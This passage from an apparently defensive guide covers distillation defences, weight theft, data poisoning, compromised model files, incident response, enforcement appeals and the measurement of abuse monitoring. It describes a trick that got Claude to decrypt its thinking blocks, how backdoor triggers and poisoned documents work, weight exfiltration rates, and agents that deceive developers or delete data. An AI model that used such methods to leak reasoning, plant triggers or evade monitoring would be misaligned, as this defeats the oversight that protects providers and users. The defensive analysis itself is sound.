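Other attempts exploited the fact that models don't retain earlier requests. The customer's software has to send the whole conversation back each time, including an encrypted record of Claude's reasoning called a "thinking block". Some distillers got Claude to decrypt and print this record by changing the text before it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the remedy, a check that the earlier messages, tools and instructions haven't changed. The check at first covered only new accounts, but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to every account that uses the API. On those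 models and some others, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it, which makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue from a new account.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, but the supporting measurement covers reasoning that distillers extracted through Anthropic's own platform. Distillers can still collect final answers and summaries, and Anthropic can't count extraction it doesn't detect.

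They can also switch to another teacher model. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Fable's safeguards hindered this. It then turned to another American company's best model and used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. A provider that protects only its newest model may therefore shift the copying to an older one.

### What honest developers pay

The check on earlier messages affects ordinary products. If a shop's assistant replaces old messages with a summary when a conversation gets long, the text before a thinking block changes, so the API returns an error and the customer gets no answer. The shop can use Anthropic's own summarising tool instead, or tell the API to discard the affected blocks. If it discards them, the model continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary fix. Software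 that adds reminders or changes the model's tools during a conversation may need similar repairs. Leaving earlier messages unchanged also lets the API reuse earlier work, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

Even with a false positive rate below 0.1%, a company that sends 50,000 requests a day could have up to 50 of them wrongly blocked, and may have to pay for them too. Accounts that repeatedly trigger the block face tighter limits.

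Hiding a model's reasoning hinders research as well. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that early research on reasoning models used Gemini's visible reasoning until Google hid it, probably for fear of distillation. Developers also lose a useful way to find out why a model gave a wrong answer.

Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and admits that a provider earns more by doing nothing. Smaller providers may find that extra revenue hard to give up.

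The most controversial defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. The US agencies recommend "subtly" altering responses, and Google says its real-time defences can reduce a student model's performance. A distiller that receives slightly wrong answers may train on them for weeks. But the objection to Fable's hidden limits on AI development also applies to this method. A provider should therefore use it only where it has strong evidence that an account is distilling its model, and never for answers someone might rely on for safety.

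Most deployers don't need these defences, because distillation mainly harms the companies that own models. But an organisation that sells access to a model it has fine-tuned, for example to analyse financial data, should watch for customers who systematically collect the model's answers. Sensible first steps are to limit query volume and to forbid customers, by contract, from training models on the answers.

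### Theft of the weights

Somebody who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, not just an imitation of the kind distillation produces. As with a model whose weights are public, none of the provider's controls apply to the copy. The thief can also train it further to remove its refusals. The provider can't later fix a weakness in the copy or take it back.

In written testimony to a US House committee in 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed espionage and economic theft alongside distillation as ways Chinese companies and state-backed operatives try to obtain American AI. Stealing a model's weights is harder than distillation because it requires an intrusion or a dishonest employee, but it is also much more damaging.

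The best-known guide to preventing the theft of model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, an American research institute. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and proposes five security levels, each named after the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
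| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing how many people can access the weights, and preparing for dishonest insiders. They thought no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would take new research and help from governments. AI agents have made skilled intrusions cheaper since the levels were published more than two years ago, so a budget that paid for an SL3 attack in 2024 may pay for a stronger one today.

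Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 under its ASL-3 Security Standard. When Anthropic introduced the standard in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The standard was meant to stop most criminal groups, but Anthropic did not claim that it would stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's 2026 description of how it protects GPT-6 Astra is similarly general, listing encryption, isolation and tighter access. Publishing every detail would help attackers, but without the details customers can't judge for themselves how well either company protects its weights.

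The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are very large compared with its answers. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. If the network allowed only 10 megabits a second, copying them would take more than nine days, and the security team would have a much better chance of noticing.

The limit is harder to set on machines that serve customers. If a service sends 100 million answers a day of 2,000 bytes each, 200 gigabytes leave it every day. A thief who could hide data in 1% of that traffic would need 500 days to copy one terabyte of weights, which is slow enough to be discouraging, but only five days to copy a ten-gigabyte model.

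A company that fine-tunes a model can use the same methods on a smaller scale. It should list every place that holds a copy of the model, including backups, test servers and employees' laptops, and delete the copies it doesn't need. It can then try to send a harmless file as large as the model out of the system to see whether the network blocks the transfer and whether anyone receives an alert.

### Poisoned training data

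An attacker can also tamper with a model through data poisoning, which means adding material to its training data to give it a hidden behaviour. The most troubling result is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger.

Developers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a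 trigger and then random words. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write nonsense whenever the trigger appeared in its prompt.

Attacks with 250 poisoned documents worked on models of every size tested, while attacks with 100 did not work reliably. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Matching the share used for the smallest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

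The result is strong evidence against relying on a large training set for protection. However, the study only tested whether models could be made to produce nonsense, which is much simpler than leaking passwords or writing unsafe code, so 250 documents may not be enough for those behaviours. The largest model in the study was also far smaller than today's leading models. An attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

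Getting poisoned examples into training data may be cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that some public image collections listed images at expired web domains. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to replace 0.01% of the images in one collection. The collection's maker can prevent this by publishing a hash of each original image, so that developers can reject images that have changed.

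Organisations that fine-tune models may be easier to attack than the makers of large models. For example, a shop might improve its assistant each month by training it on customers' conversations. An attacker could add to that data by chatting with the assistant, without breaking into anything, and 250 conversations would be hard to notice among hundreds of thousands. The shop could use at most five conversations from any one account, so the attacker would need 50 accounts. It could also train only on conversations staff have read, and look for otherwise rare phrases that appear in many of them.

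Testing the finished model is a weaker defence, because ordinary test questions won't contain the trigger. Further training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. It is therefore important to keep a record of where each training example came from and a copy of the model from before each round of training. If the team later finds a poisoned source, it can return to a copy from before that source was used and train again without it.

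### Compromised files and software

A model file can itself be dangerous, because some older formats can contain program code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, including one that gave an attacker control of the machine that loaded it. The safetensors format avoids this danger because it stores only numbers and descriptions of them.

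Attackers can also reach a model through the software around it. In late December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as one required by test versions of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. Developers who installed those versions over a five-day period got the attacker's package, which collected files and passwords from their machines. On a machine that trains a model, such a program could also have copied the weights or changed the training data.

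| Component | Check before use | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Get them from the maker's own account, compare the hash with the one the maker publishes, and prefer safetensors | A backdoor that was there when the maker published the file |
| Code that comes with a model | Read it, and run it first on a machine without passwords or internet access | Code that behaves well until a later date |
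| Training data | Record the source of every example, check hashes, and limit how much one source can supply | Poison spread across many sources |
| Software packages | Fix the exact versions and hashes, and wait a few days before installing routine updates | An attack that nobody discovers in those days |
| A supplier's fine-tuned model | Ask which base model and data the supplier used, and compare its answers with the base model's | A trigger that the comparison doesn't include |

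Waiting a few days to install an update gives other people time to discover whether it is malicious, but a company shouldn't wait when the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. It can test an urgent update on an isolated machine first.

A matching hash proves only that the buyer has the same file the maker published. If the buyer can't establish who made the model or what data went into it, the safest choice is a different model. If the buyer has to use that model, the restrictions on tools and outgoing connections that protect against prompt injection will also limit what a hidden trigger can make it do.

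## Responding when abuse is found

A team that discovers a stolen key or a customer running a fraud often has to decide within the hour how certain it needs to be before acting, what to shut off and whom to tell. It will make these decisions better with a written procedure and a named person with the authority to cut off access at night.

### The order of work

1. Confirm that the abuse is real. Compare the alert with the records, and ask whoever owns the key or account for an innocent explanation.
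2. Contain it. Cancel the key, pause the agent or suspend the account.
3. Preserve the evidence. Stop the automatic deletion of relevant records, and copy anything an attacker could still change.
4. Find related accounts, keys and machines.
5. Notify the people who can limit the harm, such as the provider, the victims and sometimes the police.
6. Restore the service once the team knows how the attacker got in and has closed that route.
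7. Correct the control that failed, and check that the correction works.

How long a team spends confirming an alert should depend on how much damage a mistake would do. Pausing a coding agent for ten minutes causes almost no disruption, so a team can do it on suspicion. Suspending a business customer could stop that customer's own product from working, so it needs better evidence unless the harm from the abuse is urgent.

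Containment can destroy evidence. If a team wipes a compromised server, it loses the files that show how the intruder got in, so it should disconnect the server and copy the disk first. Banning one account can also warn an attacker who has others, which is a reason to ban them all at the same time. But a provider shouldn't delay a ban to look for other accounts if the attacker is stealing data or someone is in danger.

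Customers of a cloud service may have to respond to an incident themselves rather than wait for the cloud company. Under AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS handles incidents in the service itself and customers handle incidents on their own side, which would normally include a stolen key.

### Choosing how severely to respond

| Response | What justifies it | Cost to an honest user |
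|---|---|---|
| Warning | A minor breach, or a pattern that may have an innocent explanation | Worry, and time spent working out what went wrong |
| Delay | A suspicion that a slower check can settle quickly | A wait |
| Reduced capability | Repeated flags in one subject on an account that otherwise looks honest | Worse answers in that subject |
| Temporary suspension | Strong evidence of serious abuse or a stolen account, while someone investigates | Days without the service |
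| Ban | Confirmed serious abuse, or breaches that continue after a warning | Loss of the account, and perhaps of work stored in it |

The milder responses suit uncertain cases. OpenAI tells some users that a request needs extra safety checks and offers them a faster, less capable model instead. It says this notice alone doesn't mean they have broken its rules.

A provider should skip the milder steps when the harm could be severe. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company aims to revoke access as soon as it finds an offence that justifies a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

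Deployers can often choose a narrower response than a provider can. If a customer keeps trying to talk the shop's assistant into refunds, the shop can send that customer's refund requests to staff and let the assistant go on answering questions about deliveries.

### What happens to a deployer whose users misbehave

After OpenAI warns an organisation about high-risk requests, it usually allows seven days before cutting off access, unless safety identifiers let it block the individual users responsible. It currently uses these individual blocks for suspicious biological or chemical activity.

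Suppose a homework app has 5,000 users and doesn't send OpenAI an identifier for each user. One user asks dozens of questions about making a toxin. OpenAI can see that the requests came from the app but not that they came from one person. It emails a warning to a developer who has left the company. The user carries on, and a week later OpenAI cuts off the app's access, so all 5,000 users get an error. With identifiers, OpenAI could have blocked only the user asking about the toxin.

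OpenAI applies separate checks to its specialised computer security models. It may temporarily cut off an entire organisation that sends no user identifiers. If the organisation does send them, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Restrictions under these checks appear to last seven days, because OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back sooner. For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer.

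| What the deployer receives | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and a warning email from OpenAI | The organisation's requests have repeatedly scored as high-risk | Find and stop the user before the deadline |
| "identifier blocked" | OpenAI has blocked one end user | Close that user's account and watch for a new one |
| "cyber_policy" | OpenAI has blocked a request, a user or the whole organisation over suspected hacking | Check whether other users' requests still work |
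| "misalignment_policy_violation" | An agent may have misunderstood its instructions | Stop the task and review what the agent did |
| An email from AWS asking about use of Bedrock | AWS has found a possible breach of its rules | Reply promptly |
| "ValidationException" after sending an image to Bedrock | Possibly a suspected child abuse image, though the error has other causes | Find the cause, and get legal advice if it is a suspected image |

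Identifiers protect other users only if the deployer sets them up carefully:

- They don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a developer who adds them to chat requests has to add them to image requests too.
- Each person needs a different one. If the homework app sent the same identifier for everybody, a block on one user would affect all 5,000, and OpenAI can't currently lift such a block.
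- For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests using a session number. A blocked visitor could get a new number by starting another session, so riskier features should require a login.

A deployer can route OpenAI's notices about an identifier to its own support or investigation team. OpenAI also sends alerts about agents by webhook, an automatic message to a web address that the deployer runs. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, these alerts concern agents that may have misread their instructions while moving sensitive data or deleting things, so they don't show that a user broke the rules.

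The webhook message contains only an alert number. The deployer's software uses it to fetch the category of concern and the request number, then finds the task in its own records. Under ZDR, the alert doesn't describe the reason, so the deployer relies even more on those records. The check runs alongside the agent's work instead of before each step, so the agent may already have deleted the files. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* adds that API projects and ChatGPT workspaces need separate webhooks, which a company using both could easily overlook.

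AWS may email a customer at the address registered for its account to ask about its use of Amazon Bedrock, and may suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply. Registering a shared address that several people read is a simple precaution against missing such an email. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to API customers depend on violations across their entire account.

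A deployer that receives a warning can quickly reduce the risk with a strict temporary filter. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one developer advised another to work on a better solution and, in the meantime, reject every request that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. Some honest users would have requests refused for a few days, but none would lose the service.

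### Wrongful enforcement

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million of the previous six months. Users filed about 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned about 42,000 bans, equal to 10.6% of the appeals filed. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* gives 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for the previous half-year, or 3.3%.

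Nobody can calculate the share of wrongful bans from these figures. Overturned bans amount to less than 0.4% of all bans, but many honest people may never have appealed. If the 10.6% applied to every ban, 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal against each ban. The rise from 3.3% could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

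Individual complaints show how a mistaken warning affects a customer. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool that exported account records from their own service. About a day after finishing it, they received a warning for cyber abuse. Neither the warning nor the reply to an appeal identified the prompt or rule involved, or what to avoid in future. OpenAI later replied that clearer information would be useful but that it had no timetable for providing it.

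*False Positive Account Deactivation* is a user's report of a worse problem. The notice contained no appeal link and directed the user to the help centre, but the deactivation also locked them out of the help chat. Outsiders can't check whether either person had broken a rule. Users would need to know how to appeal whether or not they had.

OpenAI now tells users to appeal through a link in the notice, and it has a form for people who can't open the email. It asks for the account numbers, why the decision was wrong and, if someone else used the account, the dates and the steps taken to secure it. A deployer with good logs can supply all this within an hour.

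### Designing an appeal

Providers have reason to withhold some details, because an attacker who knows what triggered a flag can avoid triggering it again. That doesn't justify hiding which rule applied or when the user sent the request. The user already has the request, and the provider can identify it without revealing how the classifier scored it.

A deployer that suspends its own users could adopt these rules:

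- The notice gives the rule, the time of the conversation, what the user has lost, how long the restriction lasts and how to appeal.
- The appeal form works for somebody who can't log in.
- A person who didn't make the original decision reads the surrounding conversation as well as the flagged message.
- The deployer sets a deadline for its answer, and meanwhile leaves low-risk features available.
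- The team that sets the filter's thresholds sees every overturned decision.

Banned users may also need copies of their data. Anthropic lets users banned from its chat service log in to export their data, though it may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation.

A deployer that believes OpenAI has blocked one of its customers by mistake should ask OpenAI to review the case before giving the customer a new identifier. Otherwise, OpenAI could think the deployer is helping a banned user return.

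### Telling other providers and victims

Providers sometimes share what they find, as Anthropic did with the dating-app fraud, but sharing can spread a mistake. If one provider wrongly identifies a customer as a criminal and three others act on its report, the customer loses access to all four services. A provider should therefore share technical details such as network addresses and hashes of repeated prompts, state how confident it is, and let the others check their own records before they act.

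Victims need a warning they can act on. For example, a company whose passwords appear in an attacker's prompts needs to know which passwords they were, when the attacker used them and whom to call with questions. The company may suspect that an unexpected email about stolen passwords is phishing, so the sender should find a security contact independently and offer a way to verify the message. The warning shouldn't include other victims' data.

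### When to go to the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account, but human reviewers had not found the credible and imminent planning that OpenAI required for a police referral.

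The Standard, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated the posts and that some urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. The shooter also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the shooter's name. The ban therefore didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT, and it may have removed the account that OpenAI was most likely to keep watching.

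OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before reviewers can consider the risk imminent. O'Leary says the company would refer the same account today.

Reporting more users also raises serious objections. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report threats of violence, many people were furious that it was scanning their conversations, according to Al-Sibai in the online magazine Futurism. Seekyoursounds reports that OpenAI wants to avoid the distress police can cause by arriving at a user's home.

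The choice is harder because such attacks are rare. Suppose a provider has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning a serious attack and discuss it with the model. If reviewers refer 90% of the planners and one in 100,000 of the other users, the police receive 45 correct reports and about 5,000 false ones. Cutting the false reports to one in a million users would still leave about 500. These figures are invented, but they show why the Tumbler Ridge case can't settle where the threshold should be. The case shows the harm that can follow one missed report, but the harm from additional false reports depends on how many there are and how the police handle them.

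Survivors and witnesses of the Tumbler Ridge shooting have sued OpenAI for negligence. In September, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that British Columbia had sued too. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

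On 3 December, a US judge ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had argued that a federal law against disclosing users' electronic communications protected the conversations, but the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT. Deployers should therefore assume that a court may one day publish their users' conversations, and perhaps their own notes on why they did or didn't act.

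A deployer can prepare by writing down its own threshold for reporting abuse. If a user appears to be about to hurt someone, staff should call the emergency services immediately, without waiting for proof. If somebody has stolen money or access, the team can preserve the evidence before filing a non-emergency report. A frightening story or an angry remark usually needs review by a second person who can see the whole conversation.

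Police may also approach the company first. OpenAI gives governments user data only after a valid legal demand, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Deployers can adopt the same rule, and should call the police force's published number to check that a request is genuine.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

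Two US state laws require "frontier developers" to report "critical safety incidents". These developers train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, so most deployers have no duties under either law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
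| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers that fail to report an incident in New York face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

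California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
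- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Ordinary misuse by a customer doesn't meet this definition. It can qualify as catastrophic harm only if the model materially contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

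On the most natural reading, neither law would have required a report about the Tumbler Ridge account, even after the shooting. The attack killed eight people and injured 27, but it didn't involve any of the listed kinds of model behaviour. A stolen API key, the dating-app fraud and the Alibaba distillation campaign wouldn't qualify either. The 24-hour rule also applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't create a general duty to warn police about a dangerous customer. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights doesn't meet the first definition until somebody is hurt.

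Deployers are more likely to have duties under older laws. European data-protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. US law requires providers to report apparent child abuse material, and Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026.

### A stolen key, hour by hour

Suppose the shop translates its product descriptions on Bedrock every night, using a long-term key that serves no other purpose, and has turned on Amazon's logging of model requests. Someone who stole the key would send requests straight to Amazon, so the shop's own software would have no record of them.

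| Time | What the team learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 02:10 | A rented server abroad sends its first request with the key. GuardDuty raises a low-severity alert soon afterwards. | Nothing, because nobody reads low-severity alerts at night |
| 09:00 | An engineer sees the alert. The job normally runs from one address and finishes by 02:00. | Asks the job's developers whether they have moved it |
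| 09:10 | They haven't. The log shows 1,400 requests from the unfamiliar address, costing $42, for emails posing as a bank. | Confirms the theft |
| 09:15 | The job isn't due to run again until 01:00. | Cancels the key and checks that it no longer works |
| 09:30 | The log's text would expire in 30 days. | Exempts it from deletion, saves a copy in a separate account and starts a written timeline |
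| 10:00 | No other key shows the address. The stolen key was in a container that a developer published on Monday, with a password to the product database. | Removes the container and changes the password |
| 11:00 | The database holds no customer data and shows no unfamiliar logins. | Records why it doesn't need to notify its customers |
| 11:30 | The thief's prompts include 212 strangers' email addresses. | Tells AWS and the bank, and reports the theft to the police |
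| 15:00 | A test translation works with short-term credentials. | Prepares the job for the night |
| Wednesday, 01:00 | The job runs from its usual address. | Checks the log for other addresses |
| Thursday | Nobody had checked the container for secrets, and the alert waited almost seven hours. | Adds an automatic scan before publication and sends this kind of alert to the person on call |

Because the translation job had its own key, the engineer could cancel that key at once without stopping the customer assistant. The GuardDuty alert mattered too, because at $6 an hour the theft was too small to trigger the shop's daily spending alert.

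Removing the container doesn't make its secrets safe, because other people may already have downloaded it. The team therefore changed the database password, even though it found no sign that anyone had used it. If the database had held European customers' addresses and somebody had read them, the shop would also have had to report this to the regulator.

Finally, the team should check that the new alert reaches someone. It can create a harmless key, use it from a network outside the company at two in the morning, and see whether the person on call gets the message.

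## Judging whether the controls work

A successful test alert shows that one control worked once, but a manager, auditor or customer has to judge all the controls together, usually from figures that the security team or the provider has chosen.

There is no agreement on what those figures should be. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops with people who build, use and test AI systems. CAISI, part of the US government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the workshops. Participants said that monitoring lacked accepted standards and that it was often unclear what to measure.

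### Six measures and how to game them

These six measures are a practical starting set for abuse monitoring.

| Measure | Definition | How to make it look good |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted abuse detected | Test cases that the monitoring finds, divided by all the test cases planted | Plant easy cases, or tell the team when to expect them |
| Time to detection | Time from the first abusive request until somebody, or an automatic control, recognises the abuse | Leave out the cases nobody found |
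| Time to containment | Time from the first abusive request until the attacker can no longer continue | Start the clock at the alert, or stop it at the first of several bans |
| False positives per thousand users | Honest users wrongly blocked, warned or suspended in a month, for every 1,000 active users | Count only users who won an appeal |
| Share of traffic covered | Requests and tool calls that the monitoring examines, divided by all of them | Count everything in the log, even if nothing examines it |
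| Appeals upheld | Appeals that the user wins, divided by all appeals decided | Make appeals difficult, or reject nearly all of them |

Workshop participants named Goodhart's law as a major difficulty. The law holds that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target. A team under pressure to report fast responses can measure from a convenient starting point. In the stolen translation key example, the team could truthfully report that it contained the theft 15 minutes after noticing it, even though the thief had access for just over seven hours.

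Undetected cases distort average detection times even more. If a team finds four of ten planted cases within an hour and never finds the other six, its average detection time is under an hour, but it missed most of the planted cases. A report should always give the number of missed cases next to the average.

Providers may prefer to report false positives per request because that figure is smaller than the share of users affected. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests at random, most honest users who send 1,000 a month will have at least one blocked that month. An average can also hide a group that the filter blocks constantly, as Fable 5's filter did with biologists. Reading a random sample of blocked requests, including those from users who never appealed, gives a better estimate of false positives.

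High coverage can be just as misleading. Suppose a shop's customer assistant handles 20,000 requests a day and its coding agent handles 200. Monitoring only the assistant would cover 99% of the traffic but miss the agent, which is the one that can read the company's code. The team should therefore report coverage separately for each product. It should also state which AI use it can't count. Rao and colleagues point out that staff with access to approved AI tools may still use personal accounts for some questions.

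The share of appeals that succeed is weak evidence by itself, because it is low both when the original decisions were careful and when the appeals process is hostile to users. An independent reviewer could instead decide afresh a random sample of restrictions, whether or not the users appealed.

### Why counting bans doesn't measure success

Providers often publish the number of accounts they have banned, which is easy to count. Suppose an adversary always needs 200 working accounts. The provider bans about 600 accounts a month if each lasts ten days, and about 3,000 if each lasts two days.

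The provider has improved in this case, because the adversary has to pay for five times as many accounts. But the adversary still has 200 working accounts. The number of bans would also have risen just as much if five times as many adversaries had arrived, with no change in detection. If the provider then learned to stop most fake accounts at sign-up, bans would fall even though its controls had improved.

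It is more useful to know how long a fraudulent account lasts, how much its operator uses it before the ban, and how often the same operator returns.

### Planted tests

Real traffic can't show what share of abuse a team detects, because nobody has a list of the abuse that went unnoticed. A team can get round this by planting abuse of its own and counting how much of it the monitoring finds:

1. Somebody outside the monitoring team writes the cases, using recent incidents and published reports, and keeps the list secret.
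2. Testers carry them out through ordinary accounts over several weeks, including nights and weekends.
3. For each case, the testers record when it began, when an alert appeared, when a person acted and when access ended.
4. The person with the list steps in before anybody reports a planted case to the police or bans a real customer over it.
5. The team finds the cause of each miss, corrects it and plants a similar case later.

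Test cases don't need to contain anything dangerous. A tester could ask the shop's assistant for ten undeserved refunds, or send the same odd prompt from 40 test accounts. Tests that involve jailbreaks or prompt injection on a hosted model may need the provider's permission.

Suppose the team catches all 60 planted cases. It could still be missing some real abuse. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be

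0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

or just under 5%. A miss rate much above 5% would therefore make a perfect score unlikely, but a rate of about 5% is still possible at 95% confidence. A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

3 / 60 = 5%.

The team would need to test about 300 cases without a miss to lower the upper limit on its miss rate to 1%. If it misses three of 60 cases, it can report a detection rate of 95%, but its true miss rate could be as high as about 12%.

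These limits apply only to abuse that resembles the planted cases, and they assume the cases are independent. Sixty rewordings of one refund trick are little better than a single case. If the 60 cases consist of ten examples of each of six kinds of abuse, the upper limit on the miss rate for any one kind is about 26%, even with a perfect score. The test provides no estimate for methods that were not planted.

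The team should also report false positives alongside detection rates, since a monitor that flagged every user would catch all 60 cases. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the filters or the tools. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security, which is another reason not to rely on one good result.

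### Outside yardsticks

Customers often ask whether a supplier follows a recognised framework. NIST's two main projects on AI security are still unfinished.

The Cyber AI Profile adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of the profile. Comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST has not published a newer draft, and its *Cyber SI Profile* still lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". The name changed because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

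NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. The project changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Earlier documents keep the old name, so a supplier that mentions both is following one scheme. So far NIST has released only an outline for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts sales. The April slides in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) give due dates between 2026 and early 2027 for the volumes on generative AI, agents and AI development. The volume for developers may draw on CAISI's draft guidance about misuse, but NIST describes the resources for that as "pending".

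*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI, contains 13 principles, one of which is to monitor the system's behaviour. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. ETSI based the standard on a UK government code of practice, which requires operators to log what the system and its users do and advises them to analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC's advice to look for failed tool calls is in line with ETSI's requirements.

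OWASP, a nonprofit, also publishes lists of common software weaknesses, including ten for applications built on language models. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, a companion to ATT&CK, covers attacks on AI systems themselves.

| Yardstick | Status in December 2026 | Advice on abuse monitoring | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Track what AI systems do and how staff use AI tools; inputs and outputs "may be monitored" | Targets for detection, and abuse that isn't a cybersecurity matter, such as romance fraud |
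| NIST's control overlays | Outline for predictive AI only | None yet for hosted language models | The volumes most relevant to providers and deployers |
| ETSI's baseline requirements | Adopted | Log the actions of the system and its users, and look for anomalies | A minimum detection rate |
| OWASP's list for language models | In use (2025 edition) | Limit and monitor heavy use, which may be an attempt to run up costs or copy the model | Customers who use a secure application to harm other people |
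| MITRE ATLAS | In use | Log the model's inputs and outputs | How common each attack is, and how much of it monitoring should catch |

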